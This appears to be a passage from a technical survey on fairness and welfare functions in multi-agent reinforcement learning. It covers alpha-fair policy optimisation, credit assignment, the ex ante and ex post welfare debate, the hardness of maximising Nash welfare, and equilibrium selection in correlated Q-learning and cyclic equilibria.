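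The researchers compared alpha-fair versions of HATRPO and HAPPO, with α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5, with the ordinary versions trained on the sum of rewards. They measured the total apples eaten and the Gini index of the agents' shares. In Harvest, all the algorithms learned to make the apples last through the 500-step episodes. The alpha-fair versions ate slightly more apples than the ordinary ones and had lower Gini indices. A higher α generally led to more equal shares. HAPPO with α = 1.5 was an exception, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of tuning it. In CleanUp, a higher α also led to more equal shares, but the alpha-fair versions ate barely more apples than the ordinary ones.

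The experiments also included Fair MAPPO, an earlier and simpler algorithm by the same researchers, which maximises Nash welfare and updates all agents at once without a theoretical guarantee. It matched alpha-fair HATRPO on both measures in Harvest and seemed to do better than the new algorithms in CleanUp, so their theoretical guarantee has not yet led to a clear practical advantage. The small differences warrant caution in any case, because the shading around the learning curves shows variation within a moving window of training, not variation between independent runs.

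Training became unstable above α = 1, and alpha-fair HAPPO with α = 1.5 had sharp drops in the number of apples eaten in CleanUp. The instability comes from the weights, as can be seen by comparing an agent whose value is 0 with one whose value is 9.9 when ν is 0.1, the setting Xu and colleagues used.

| α | Weight at V = 0 | Weight at V = 9.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 0.316 | 10 |
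| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 31.6 | 0.0316 | 1,000 |

At α = 1.5 the successful agent has almost no influence, and everyone's training depends on the least successful one. If that agent explores badly or gets stuck, the whole group receives a poor training signal. Errors in the value estimates also matter more at higher α. Mistaking a value of 0 for 0.1 cuts the weight from 31.6 to 11.2 at α = 1.5, but only from 3.2 to 2.2 at α = 0.5. Smaller policy changes partly help. In CleanUp, the KL divergence limit for HATRPO at α = 1.5 was a tenth of the limit at lower values. This makes training steadier but slower, and it means that runs with different values of α can also differ in their KL limit. The method also requires positive rewards, and the theory requires every agent to see the full state.

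### Who deserves the credit

Oddly, agents trained on fairness eat more apples than agents trained to maximise the number of apples. No policy can yield more apples than the best utilitarian policy, so the agents trained to maximise apples must have failed to find it.

The gap was much larger in the earlier paper by Xu and colleagues, which introduced Fair MAPPO. Seven agents played CleanUp in short episodes of 100 steps. Agents trained on Nash welfare ate about 120 apples per episode in total, in similar shares. Agents trained on the sum with the same kind of algorithm ate about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. The others cleaned the river or did nothing. The Gini index was near 0.8; it would have been 0.86 if one agent had eaten everything.

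Part of the explanation is the credit assignment problem, which Zhong and colleagues describe as an agent's difficulty in working out its own contribution to a joint reward. When an agent receives the group's total as its reward, that total changes mostly for reasons unrelated to what the agent just did. If the apple counts of seven agents vary independently and by similar amounts, the total has seven times the variance of one agent's count. An agent would then need about seven times as many episodes to detect that its own harvesting increases the reward. An agent that learns only from its own apples avoids this noise but never learns to clean, since cleaning directly benefits only the others.

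Xu and colleagues suggest that Nash welfare helps because dividing by the values reduces the weight of other agents' rewards. This can only be true for agents that have fallen behind. If all agents have the same value, the fair advantage is the ordinary sum of advantages rescaled, and it is just as noisy. If two agents have values of 20 and 2, the poorer agent's advantage counts ten times as much as the richer one's. The poorer agent then gets a clear signal about its own actions, but the richer agent learns mostly from the poorer agent's rewards. Consistent with this, Fair MAPPO did better when agents put an altruism weight of 0.7 on one another's payoffs than when they fully shared the objective.

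A more direct remedy is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose agent 1 harvests 10 apples if agent 2 cleans the river and 4 if it does not. The shared total of 10 does not measure each agent's contribution. Without the cleaner, the total would have been 4, so the cleaner's contribution is 6. Without the harvester, it would have been 0, so the harvester's contribution is 10. These contributions add up to 16, more than the group produced. This does no harm in training, because each agent needs only a signal of whether its own action helped.

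Garrido-Merchán relates credit assignment to the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that divides a joint product by averaging each agent's contribution over all the orders in which the agents could have joined. In an example with two agents, agent 1 adds 4 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its share is 7. Agent 2 adds 0 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its share is 3. The shares add up to 10, the agents' joint product. The exact value takes much more computation in larger groups, because the number of possible orders grows rapidly.

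Neither kind of credit changes who eats the apples. The cleaner may get a credit of 3 or 6 for learning and still have a payoff of 0. Such an outcome has the lowest possible score under both Nash welfare and maximin. To raise the score, the agents would have to take turns cleaning.

### Settling on different optima

Even with good credit assignment, agents may not end up at the same optimum. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating a common-payoff game as one decision problem preserves the highest attainable value but loses information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. This loss is harmless for a central controller, which can pick any of them, but agents that choose separately may pick different ones.

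In the symmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, agents trained on the sum of their payoffs have no reason to prefer either concert. A pair that trains together will usually settle on one by chance. But if a designer combines agents from two separately trained pairs, they may have learned to go to different concerts, in which case they get nothing. This can happen even though both agents are maximising the same function and each has a policy that was optimal with its original partner.

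Agents can also agree on the wrong optimum, as independent learners do in the three-action game described earlier, and sequential updates do not remove this problem. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses another three-action game with a shared reward, and shows by exact calculation that both HAPPO and MAPPO, a widely used method with simultaneous updates, quickly settle on an inferior equilibrium. Its remedy is to reward agents for keeping some randomness in their behaviour, so that they continue to try actions that look poor at first. These agents found the best equilibrium even when they started out favouring the inferior one. However, they never become fully predictable, which is a disadvantage in games where mismatched actions greatly reduce the reward.

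Designers sometimes avoid mismatches by giving all agents the same network. This speeds up learning, since every agent's experience improves the shared policy, but it can rule out a division of labour. If two agents earn a reward only when they choose different actions, identical policies succeed at most half the time. Zhong and colleagues show that in extreme cases the loss from sharing a policy grows exponentially with the number of agents. Including each agent's identity in the network's input helps, though agents with different roles still interfere with one another's learning. In experiments with HATRPO, *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that sharing parameters and updating the agents in a fixed order each led to worse policies. Division of labour matters in games like CleanUp, where a group needs some agents to clean so that apples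 keep growing and others to harvest them.

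## Applying the function before or after averaging over chance and time

The agents in CleanUp could share the cleaning by each doing some every day, taking turns, or drawing lots. All three might give them the same expected payoffs, but drawing lots can leave one agent cleaning for the whole run, and taking turns leaves someone without apples every day. A designer with a non-linear welfare function therefore has to decide whether to apply it to expected or realised payoffs, and whether to apply it to each step or to the whole run.

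Economists call a judgement ex ante if it comes before the uncertainty resolves and ex post if it comes afterwards. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out that both the Pareto principle and welfare criteria come in these two versions. Write G_i for the total discounted reward that agent i actually gets in one run, so that V_i is the average of G_i over runs. The two versions of a welfare function are then

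ex ante: W(V_1, …, V_n),

ex post: E[W(G_1, …, G_n)].

The ex ante and ex post versions are equal for the utilitarian sum, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For a concave W, such as the minimum, the ex post version is never higher than the ex ante version. The policy gradients in the previous section weight agents by their values V_i, so they optimize the ex ante version.

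When payoffs are certain, maximising Nash welfare as a product, as the product's n-th root (the geometric mean) or as its logarithm leads to the same choice, but averages of the three can rank gambles differently. Suppose two agents can have (5, 5) for certain or toss a coin between (1, 1) and (8, 8). The average product is 25 for the first option and 32.5 for the second, although each agent's expected payoff from the second is only 4.5. The average geometric mean is 5 for the first and 4.5 for the second. The ex post calculations below therefore use the geometric mean, as Fan and colleagues do in their theory. In their experiments, they switch to the logarithm and call it equivalent, which is true only when the outcome does not depend on chance.

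### Splitting a task, taking turns and tossing coins

Hall and colleagues illustrate the choice with a task that a controller must assign twice. If one agent does the task alone, it bears a cost of 10 and the other bears none. If the two agents split it, each bears 8. The aim is to keep the larger cost low, which is maximin for costs. J_t is the pair of costs at stage t, and C gives the larger cost in a pair. The expectation E and the sum over stages Σ can each be applied before or after C, which gives four orders.

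| C applies to | Formula | Always split | Alternate | Fresh coin each stage | One coin decides who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs per stage | Σ C(E[J_t]) | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Realised costs per stage | Σ E[C(J_t)] | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected totals | C(E[Σ J_t]) | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Realised totals | E[C(Σ J_t)] | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Splitting is best for realised costs per stage, because any other choice leaves someone with a cost of 10. Coins are best for expected costs per stage, because each agent's expected cost is then 5. Alternating is best for realised totals, whether or not a single coin decides who goes first, because both agents always end up with 10. Fresh coins give one agent both tasks half of the time, which makes the larger total 20 in those cases and 15 on average. For expected totals, alternating and both kinds of coin tie at 10.

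Under the utilitarian sum, the order makes no difference. Splitting has a combined cost of 32 and every other policy 20.

Realised costs per stage are the strictest test, since no policy scores better in that row than in any other. Expected totals are the most lenient. Neither of the other two is always stricter, because one lets good and bad chance outcomes offset each other, while the other does this for good and bad stages.

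Luck matters less over a long run. Over 100 stages, the larger total averages about 540 with a fresh coin toss at each stage, compared with 500 for alternating and 800 for splitting. Applying the function to realised totals now gives nearly the same result as applying it to expected totals. Applying it to each stage separately still makes a large difference, since alternating then scores 1,000 instead of 500.

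Hall and colleagues also simulated a bus operator who divides 4 spare buses each day between a city with 6 buses and a suburb with 3. Demand in the suburb is fixed, while demand in the city switches at random between moderate and high. A zone's payoff is the total waiting time that the spares save its travellers. Two extra buses cut the average wait from 5 minutes to 3.75 in the city and from 10 to 6 in the suburb, but the city has more travellers. Buses sometimes need a day of maintenance, more often in the city.

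Over 1,000 simulated weeks, all four orders sent more spares to the city under the utilitarian sum and gave the same result, but they differed under maximin. With realised payoffs per day, the operator sent more buses to the suburb on busy days to match the city's gains. This kept the zones equal each day, but both saved less time over the week than under the other orders. The two ex ante versions favoured the city on busy days and compensated the suburb on moderate ones. They came close to equality in a typical week, when about a quarter of the days were busy, but left a large gap between the zones in a week when every day was busy. With realised totals, the operator kept track of which zone was behind and greatly reduced the gap in both kinds of week.

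Totals look like the better target on these results, but Hall and colleagues mention that people may find judging each step easier to accept. A promise of extra power tomorrow may not satisfy a household that has no power today while its neighbour's lights are on.

### Diamond's coin and Harsanyi's reply

Economists have disagreed over whether to use expected or realised payoffs since Diamond (1967) attacked a premise of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. Epstein and Segal (1992) retell his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A, for payoffs of (1, 0), or toss a coin to decide who gets it, for payoffs of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If society is indifferent between these two outcomes, expected-utility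 theory requires it to be indifferent between giving the good to A and tossing the coin. Many people would prefer the coin toss, because it gives B a fair chance.

An ex ante function can express this preference. The Nash product of expected payoffs is 0 if A gets the good for certain and 0.25 if the coin decides. An ex post function that satisfies anonymity assigns both options the same value, because one citizen ends up with 1 and the other with 0 either way.

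Fan and colleagues use nearly the same payoffs to argue for the opposite side. One policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another gives both of them slightly less than 0.5, say 0.49, for certain. Ex ante Nash welfare ranks the first policy higher, although one user gets nothing in every run. Ex post Nash welfare ranks the second higher, but this overrides a unanimous preference, since both users have a higher expected payoff under the first. Ex ante functions violate Harsanyi's premise that the group's preferences follow expected-utility theory, and ex post functions violate his Pareto condition for gambles. By his theorem, only a weighted sum of utilities satisfies both.

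Harsanyi (1975), in *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, defended the sum with two replies to Diamond, which Epstein and Segal discuss. He first argued that once A has won the coin toss, the government again faces a choice between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so by the same reasoning it should toss the coin again, and so on forever. His second reply was that chance already determines people's genes and circumstances, and he asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery". If randomising had moral value, a policy of randomly redistributing genes would seem to have some too.

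Epstein and Segal answer the first point by denying that the government faces the same choice again. B has had a fair chance and lost, so the two claims are no longer equal. They illustrate this with two people who must share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The planner maximises the product of expected payoffs, so the best plan is to toss a coin for health and give each person one unit of money. Each person then expects 7.

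Suppose person 1 wins the health. Carrying out the plan gives payoffs of (12, 2), with a product of 24. Giving both units of money to person 2 instead gives (10, 3), with a product of 30. A planner who applies the same function again therefore abandons the plan. To stick to it, the planner must add to each person's payoff what that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for person 1 and 12 for person 2. The products are then 14 × 14 = 196 for the plan and 12 × 15 = 180 for giving both units of money to person 2.

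This makes the ex ante view consistent, but it requires a planner who remembers what might have happened. The answer to the second reply is weaker. Epstein and Segal say that if nature has already tossed the coin, another toss may add nothing, but their theory does not specify the point from which to start counting chances. If that point is before birth, someone born with a severe disadvantage has already had a fair chance and has no further claim to one, which few people who like Diamond's example would accept.

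### Settling the matter early or late

The planner's change of mind is one example of a wider problem. Suppose a fair coin toss determines the payoffs of two agents. On heads they get (3, 1), and on tails they have 2 units to divide. If they wait for the coin, maximizing Nash welfare divides the 2 units equally, and their expected payoffs are (2, 1). If they decide beforehand, the product of expected payoffs is highest when agent 2 gets both units on tails, which gives each agent an expected payoff of 1.5. Agent 1 therefore prefers to wait, while agent 2 prefers to decide beforehand. Timing makes no difference when the objective is the sum of payoffs, because the expected total is 3 either way.

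Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, determined which rules avoid such conflicts. His first theorem assumes linearity, meaning that the agents expect the same payoffs whether they apply the rule before or after the uncertainty resolves. Any Pareto optimal rule that satisfies linearity is utilitarian. The second theorem replaces linearity with concavity, a weaker condition under which no agent expects less from applying the rule before the uncertainty resolves than from applying it after. If a Pareto optimal rule satisfies concavity, and removing unchosen options does not change its choice, then it is either utilitarian or egalitarian.

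"Egalitarian" here means a rule of equal gains that discards any surplus. In the example, if the agents wait, such a rule gives (1, 1) on heads, discarding 2 units, and (1, 1) on tails. Settling early gives each agent 1.5, so both prefer it. A maximin rule that keeps the surplus gives (3, 1) on heads and has the same conflict as Nash welfare. The theorem therefore implies that any compromise between the sum and strict equality will sometimes give one agent a reason to delay the decision and another a reason to hurry it.

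Software that replans repeatedly can run into this problem even if no agent asks for a delay. Hall and colleagues describe a controller that plans household energy use over a fixed horizon, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Under maximin, one plan gave a household no grid energy at first and compensated it later. If every new plan also postpones the compensation, it may never arrive. In a related simulation, they reduced the capacity of one power line. The plans under maximin spread the burden over all households, but once the controller had replanned at every step, the worst-affected household bore a larger burden than under the utilitarian sum. The total cost was also 13 percent higher.

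### Why the Bellman equation fails

Reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, which for a single reward is

V(s) = max over actions a of (r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)).

The equation assumes that the best continuation from a state does not depend on what happened before. This assumption can fail for Nash welfare, as in the earlier two-step task that began with payoffs of (6, 0).

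What still works depends on the order of aggregation, as Hall and colleagues explain:

- **Realised payoffs per step.** The welfare of each step is a single number, so it can serve as an ordinary reward, and the Bellman equation holds.
- **Expected payoffs per step.** The best action in one state depends on what the policy would do in other states that could have occurred at the same step. Planning backwards still works, but it has to choose actions for all states together.
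- **Expected totals.** The standard recursion fails, but another method replaces it. The planner chooses how often to be in each state and take each action at each step. Expected totals are linear in these frequencies, so a concave welfare function gives a convex optimisation problem, and maximin gives a linear program.
- **Realised totals.** The frequencies are not enough, because it matters which rewards occur in the same run. The best action can depend on the past.

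For expected totals, a policy needs to know only the state and the time, provided it can randomise. For realised totals it also needs the rewards so far, but not the full history. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that a version of the Bellman equation holds again if the value function takes three inputs: the state s, the vector R of rewards received so far, and the number of steps left t. With no steps left, the value is W(R). Otherwise it is

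V(s, R, t) = max over a of expected V(next state, R + new discounted rewards, t − 1).

A plan that is best at the start under this equation is still best later on, so maximizing expected welfare never gives the agent a reason to change its plan partway through. Maximizing an ex ante function can. The agent has to remember what everyone has received, but not what they might have received.

### Why expected Nash welfare is hard to maximise

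The extra input adds a lot of computation because there can be a huge number of possible reward vectors. Fan and colleagues proved that maximising expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, even in deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions. This means that, unless P = NP, there is some fixed ratio to the optimum that no efficient algorithm can guarantee.

The proof turns the problem of dividing indivisible items into a decision process. Each item is a state, and each action gives the current item to one of the users, who receives its worth as a reward. A good policy is then a good division of the items, and computer scientists already knew that finding one is APX-hard for Nash welfare. If two users each value three items at 5, 4 and 3, the best division gives one user the first item and the other user the rest, for payoffs of (5, 7) and a geometric mean of 5.92. Finding this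 division requires comparing combinations, and the number of combinations doubles with each new item.

The ex ante version needs no such search here, because tossing a coin for each item gives both users an expected payoff of 6, and no policy has a higher Nash welfare of expected payoffs. But this policy does badly ex post. The geometric mean of the payoffs averages only 4.19, because a quarter of the time one user gets everything.

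The hardness proof uses many users and many items, so it does not rule out good algorithms for two or three users. Fan and colleagues offered an early practical method, Welfare Q-Learning. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table of the future reward expected from each action in each state. Welfare Q-Learning stores a separate expected reward for each user in each entry. To choose an action, the agent adds each user's rewards so far to these expected rewards and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare.

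Memory can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, chance gives a reward of 1 to one of n users, and the agent then gives 1 to all users but one. A policy with memory can always leave out the user who already has a reward, so everyone ends up with 1. A policy that ignores the past leaves out that user with probability 1/n, and otherwise someone ends up with nothing.

But Welfare Q-Learning uses past rewards only when it chooses the current action. It computes its table entries as if later choices will ignore those rewards. Suppose the users have received (0, 10), and the agent can either take (2, 0) and stop or move to a state that offers (1, 1) or (10, 0). The table entry for moving is (1, 1), because that has the higher welfare on its own. The agent therefore compares totals of (2, 10) and (1, 11), stops, and misses the possible total of (10, 10).

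Fan and colleagues claim that the method's table converges, but not that the method finds the best policy. Their proof assumes that similar tables always lead to similar updates, which is false when two actions are nearly tied. For example, if one table values two actions at (1.01, 4) and (4, 1), and another values them at (1, 4) and (4, 1.01), the tables differ by at most 0.01. But the method selects a different action for each table, and the selected vectors differ by 2.99. The proof therefore does not establish convergence, though convergence may still be common in practice.

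Peng and colleagues, who had all worked on Welfare Q-Learning, later used the extended Bellman equation directly. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds each agent's accumulated reward down to a point on a grid and computes the best action for every combination of state, rounded rewards and remaining time. For a smooth welfare function, a fine enough grid makes the result as close to optimal as desired. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions but exponential in the number of agents. With 100 steps and a grid spacing of 1, there are about 10,000 possible reward vectors for two agents and 10 billion for five.

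RAVI was tested on a simulated taxi that serves several queues of passengers, each with its own reward. With five queues, it reached an average geometric mean of 2.31, compared with 1.18 for Welfare Q-Learning. Three simpler methods scored zero because they left at least one queue unserved in every run. With two queues and maximin welfare, however, RAVI scored 3.00, while a policy that gave each queue a fixed share of the time scored 4.07. An optimal policy would have scored at least as high, so RAVI had not found one. The experiments used a coarser grid than the guarantee requires.

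### Expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns

Researchers who study learning with several rewards call the ex ante version scalarised expected returns (SER) and the ex post version expected scalarised returns (ESR), where "scalarised" means turned into a single number.

A small example from Peng and colleagues shows how ESR and SER can lead to different choices. A taxi robot in neighbourhood A has three time steps left. It can serve A three times, serve each neighbourhood once, or drive to B and serve it twice, for rewards of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). Under ESR with Nash welfare, the best choice is (1, 1), the only option that leaves no neighbourhood with zero. Under SER, the best choice is a coin toss between the other two, because its expected rewards of (1.5, 1) have higher Nash welfare than (1, 1).

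Fan and colleagues favour maximising expected welfare (ESR) because a policy should not count as fair if it is unfair in every run. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximising expected welfare cannot ensure fairness, because the welfare function is non-linear, and that one must maximise the welfare of expected returns instead. However, non-linearity explains why the two objectives differ but gives no reason to prefer either.

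The same paper also states that the best action under its objective generally depends on the rewards already received. This dependence is characteristic of ESR. The paper's method feeds running totals of the rewards into the network that adjusts the policy. For SER, the frequency method implies that a randomised policy that knows only the state and the time can match the expected totals of any policy with a longer memory. Memory may still help a policy that cannot randomise or does not know the time.

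It is better to choose based on how people will experience the payoffs. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games*, recommend SER if the same game repeats and the user's welfare depends on the average payoff, and ESR if a single play matters. For the taxi robot, SER makes sense if the same residents need rides every day, since each neighbourhood will win the coin toss about equally often. If the robot makes one trip with medical supplies, the neighbourhood that loses the toss gets little from having had a chance. Someone who agrees with Diamond would still want a coin toss if there were only enough supplies for one neighbourhood.

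### Effects on equilibria

Whether a game has an equilibrium can also depend on the criterion. Rădulescu and colleagues study games in which each agent receives a vector of payoffs and converts it into a number with its own function. Under ESR, the agents can convert every cell of the payoff matrix into numbers before play starts, which produces an ordinary game. Nash's theorem guarantees that this game has an equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. SER gives the same equilibria if the functions are linear, but otherwise the game may have none under SER.

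Their example has two agents with three actions each, and both agents receive the same vector.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Middle** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Right** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Agent 1 picks the row and scores a vector by the sum of its squared entries, which rewards imbalance. Agent 2 picks the column and scores the vector by the product of its entries, which rewards balance. Under SER, agent 2 can always choose a mixture that brings the expected vector to (2, 2). But agent 1 then gains by always playing left or always playing right, which unbalances the expected vector again. There is no equilibrium because one of the agents can always gain by changing its strategy.

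Under ESR, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which agent 1 plays left or right with equal probability and agent 2 plays the middle column. Every play then yields (3, 1) or (1, 3). Either vector is worth 10 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, and neither agent can do better by changing strategy alone. Under SER, the same strategies have an expected vector of (2, 2), which is worth only 8 to agent 1, who would get 10 by always playing left.

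The equilibrium is missing because agent 1 prefers imbalanced payoffs. If every agent's function is continuous and quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two payoff vectors is never worse than the worse of the two, each agent's best responses form a convex set, and the standard existence proof also works under SER. Nash welfare, maximin and alpha-fairness all meet this condition for positive payoffs, so agents that apply them to expected payoffs always have an equilibrium, though it may differ from the one under ESR.

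When agents act on a shared signal, each can average its payoffs before or after hearing it. Suppose a mediator always recommends the middle column to agent 2, and recommends left to agent 1 with probability 0.75 and right with probability 0.25. Once agent 1 has heard "left", it expects (3, 1), worth 10, and has no reason to disobey. The same is true after it hears "right", and agent 2 has no reason to disobey either. But if agent 1 averages over all the signals it might hear, its expected vector is (2.5, 1.5), worth 8.5, and it would do better to always play left. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest averaging after the signal when one signal lasts for many plays, as when an electricity price stays fixed for an hour while households repeatedly decide whether to run their appliances.

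## Choosing among equilibria with a welfare function

Agents that all maximise the same welfare function have no reason to abandon a joint policy that maximises it, but agents with their own goals may. For example, the designer of a routing app cannot stop each driver wanting the quickest way home, and so can only recommend joint policies that no driver would gain by abandoning. The designer then uses the welfare function to choose among these equilibria, even if another joint policy would give higher welfare.

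### Incentive constraints

In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by disobeying the mediator. If the mediator draws joint actions from a known distribution p, this means that for every agent i, every action x that the mediator might recommend to it and every alternative y,

Σ p(x, b) × [V_i(x, b) − V_i(y, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations b of the other agents' actions. Dividing the left-hand side by the probability of hearing x gives the agent's expected loss from playing y instead.

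These constraints are linear in the probabilities, and so is each agent's expected payoff. Maximising the sum of expected payoffs over all correlated equilibria is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Maximin needs one extra variable, z. The program maximises z subject to the same constraints and to every agent's expected payoff being at least z.

Nash equilibria are harder to search than correlated equilibria because agents randomise independently, which makes the joint probabilities products of individual ones and the constraints nonlinear. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) points out that even finding one Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist. The same paper defines coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser version of correlated equilibrium in which each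 agent must decide whether to obey before it hears its recommendation. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when each agent has two actions.

### Chicken and the price of stability

In the game of chicken, both drivers get 6 if both swerve, a lone swerver gets 2 and the other driver 7, and both get 0 if they crash. Let a be the probability that both swerve, b that only driver 1 does, c that only driver 2 does, and d that they crash. There are four constraints:

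- Driver 1, told to swerve: 6a + 2b ≥ 7a, so a ≤ 2b.
- Driver 2, told to swerve: a ≤ 2c.
- Driver 1, told to go straight: 7c ≥ 6c + 2d, so 2d ≤ c.
- Driver 2, told to go straight: 2d ≤ b.

The expected total is 12a + 9(b + c). Crashes add nothing to the total, so the best scheme has d = 0 and a total of 9 + 3a. Adding the first two constraints gives a ≤ b + c = 1 − a, so a is at most 1/2. The optimum is therefore the scheme that first illustrated correlated equilibrium. Both players swerve half of the time and each one-sided outcome occurs a quarter of the time, which gives each player an expected payoff of 5.25. Maximin selects the same scheme, since the smaller payoff cannot exceed half the total.

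Without the constraints, both drivers would always swerve and get 6 each. The price of stability is the ratio of the best total to the best stable total, which here is 12/10.5, or about 1.14. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the ratio is 3, because mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. The ratio is 1 in both the Stag Hunt and the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. In the latter, every shared-coin mixture of the two concerts is stable, and the welfare functions disagree just as they did without the constraints.

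A stable outcome can still have low welfare. A mediator could recommend a crash with probability 1/5 and each one-sided outcome with probability 2/5, and both drivers would obey. Each driver's expected payoff would be 3.6, for a total of 7.2, which is lower than the total in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

### Correlated Q-learning

*Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald and Hall, 2003) extended this selection to Markov games. The method keeps a table for each agent, in which Q_i(s, a) estimates agent i's total discounted reward if the agents take joint action a in state s and then follow the selected policy.

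1. In state s, treat the entries Q_1(s, ·), …, Q_n(s, ·) as a payoff matrix and solve for the selected correlated equilibrium.
2. Draw a joint action a from it, or occasionally a random one for exploration, and observe every agent's reward r_i and the next state s′.
3. Solve the program for s′ as well, and let V_i(s′) be agent i's expected payoff in the solution.
4. Move Q_i(s, a) a small step towards r_i + γV_i(s′), for every agent.

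Suppose a joint action gives both agents a reward of 1 and leads to a single round of chicken, with γ = 0.9. If the rule selects the equilibrium worth 5.25 to each agent, both agents' entries for that action move towards 1 + 0.9 × 5.25 = 5.725. If it selects the equilibrium worth (7, 2), they move towards 7.3 and 2.8. So the choice of equilibrium in one state changes the payoff matrices in all the states that lead to it.

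Greenwald and Hall defined four selection rules:

- **Utilitarian:** maximise the sum of the agents' payoffs.
- **Egalitarian:** maximise the smallest payoff (this is maximin welfare).
- **Republican:** maximise the largest payoff.
- **Libertarian:** each agent finds the correlated equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its own part in it.

In chicken, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules select the correlated equilibrium that gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25, and the republican rule selects (7, 2) or (2, 7). Under the libertarian rule, each driver picks the equilibrium in which the other swerves, so both go straight and crash. The drivers' combined play need not be an equilibrium, even though each driver's action comes from one.

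The four variants converged to equilibrium policies in a set of small test games. One of these, a grid game from Hu and Wellman's *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2003), resembles the game of chicken. Two agents start in the bottom corners of a three-by-three grid and race to a shared goal at the top centre, where both score if they arrive together. The route through the square between them is safe, but only one agent can fit in that square, and a move straight up from either corner fails half of the time. If one agent takes the safe route, it always scores, and the other scores about half of the time. Maximizing the sum doesn't determine who gets the safe route, whereas maximin selects a coin toss for it. Hu and Wellman's method, which computes a Nash equilibrium in each state, sometimes failed to converge in this game, which has three sets of equilibrium values. It always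 converged in a similar game with only one set.

Another test was a simplified soccer game, in which two players on a small grid each try to carry the ball into the other's goal. The game has no deterministic equilibrium because a predictable attacker is easy to block. Correlated Q-learning converged in this game, but ordinary Q-learning did not. Soccer is zero-sum, and all correlated equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, so this result is about convergence, not the choice of welfare function. Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) later proved that some variants converge in zero-sum and common-interest games, the two classes where the choice of welfare function matters least.

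The method is also hard to use with self-interested agents. Someone has to see all the rewards, solve the program and send each agent a private recommendation. If the agents instead solve it separately, they need identical tables and the same rule for breaking ties, or one may follow (7, 2) while the other follows (2, 7).

### Limits of choosing state by state

Picking the best equilibrium in each state can miss a better equilibrium of the whole game. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma once and then a game with two equilibria, worth (4, 4) and (1, 1), with no discounting. They could agree to play the good equilibrium only if both cooperated first. An agent that defected would then gain 2 now and lose 3 later, so both would cooperate and get 7 each in total. But the utilitarian rule selects (4, 4) in the second game whatever happened in the first, so both agents defect in the first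 and get only 5 each in total. The egalitarian rule also ignores what each agent has already received, so it may do nothing for an agent that has fallen behind.

In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005) found a deeper problem in a game with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.75.

| State | Action | Rewards | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (agent 1 chooses) | Keep | 1, 0 | 1 |
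| 1 (agent 1 chooses) | Send | 0, 3 | 2 |
| 2 (agent 2 chooses) | Keep | 3, 1 | 2 |
| 2 (agent 2 chooses) | Send | 0, 0 | 1 |

Agent 2 prefers to send if agent 1 sends and to keep if agent 1 keeps, while agent 1 prefers to do the opposite of what agent 2 does. In the only equilibrium in stationary policies (ones that depend only on the current state), agent 1 sends with probability 2/3 and agent 2 with probability 5/12.

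The Q-values of that equilibrium do not determine these probabilities. In state 1 they are (4, 4) for keeping and (4, 6) for sending, and in state 2 they are (7, 4) for keeping and (3, 4) for sending. The agent choosing in each state is indifferent, as it must be to randomise. A utilitarian rule would break the ties by having agent 1 always send and agent 2 always keep. This is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 would then rather send. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game of this type there is another with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium, so no rule that uses only the Q-values can be right in both.

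They proposed a different target, the cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents rotate through a fixed list of policies and none gains by deviating at any point. In this game, repeatedly updating the values from zero leads to a cycle of five policies. Agent 2 keeps three times and then sends, and agent 1 sends straight back. Over these five steps, agent 1 collects 9 and agent 2 collects 6. Together the agents average 3 per step, but they would get 4 if agent 2 always kept. Only one agent chooses in each state, so the selected equilibrium is that agent's best action, and the welfare function can only break ties.

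In 26 percent of random games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions, none of the selection rules that Zinkevich and colleagues tried reached a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99 percent of the time.

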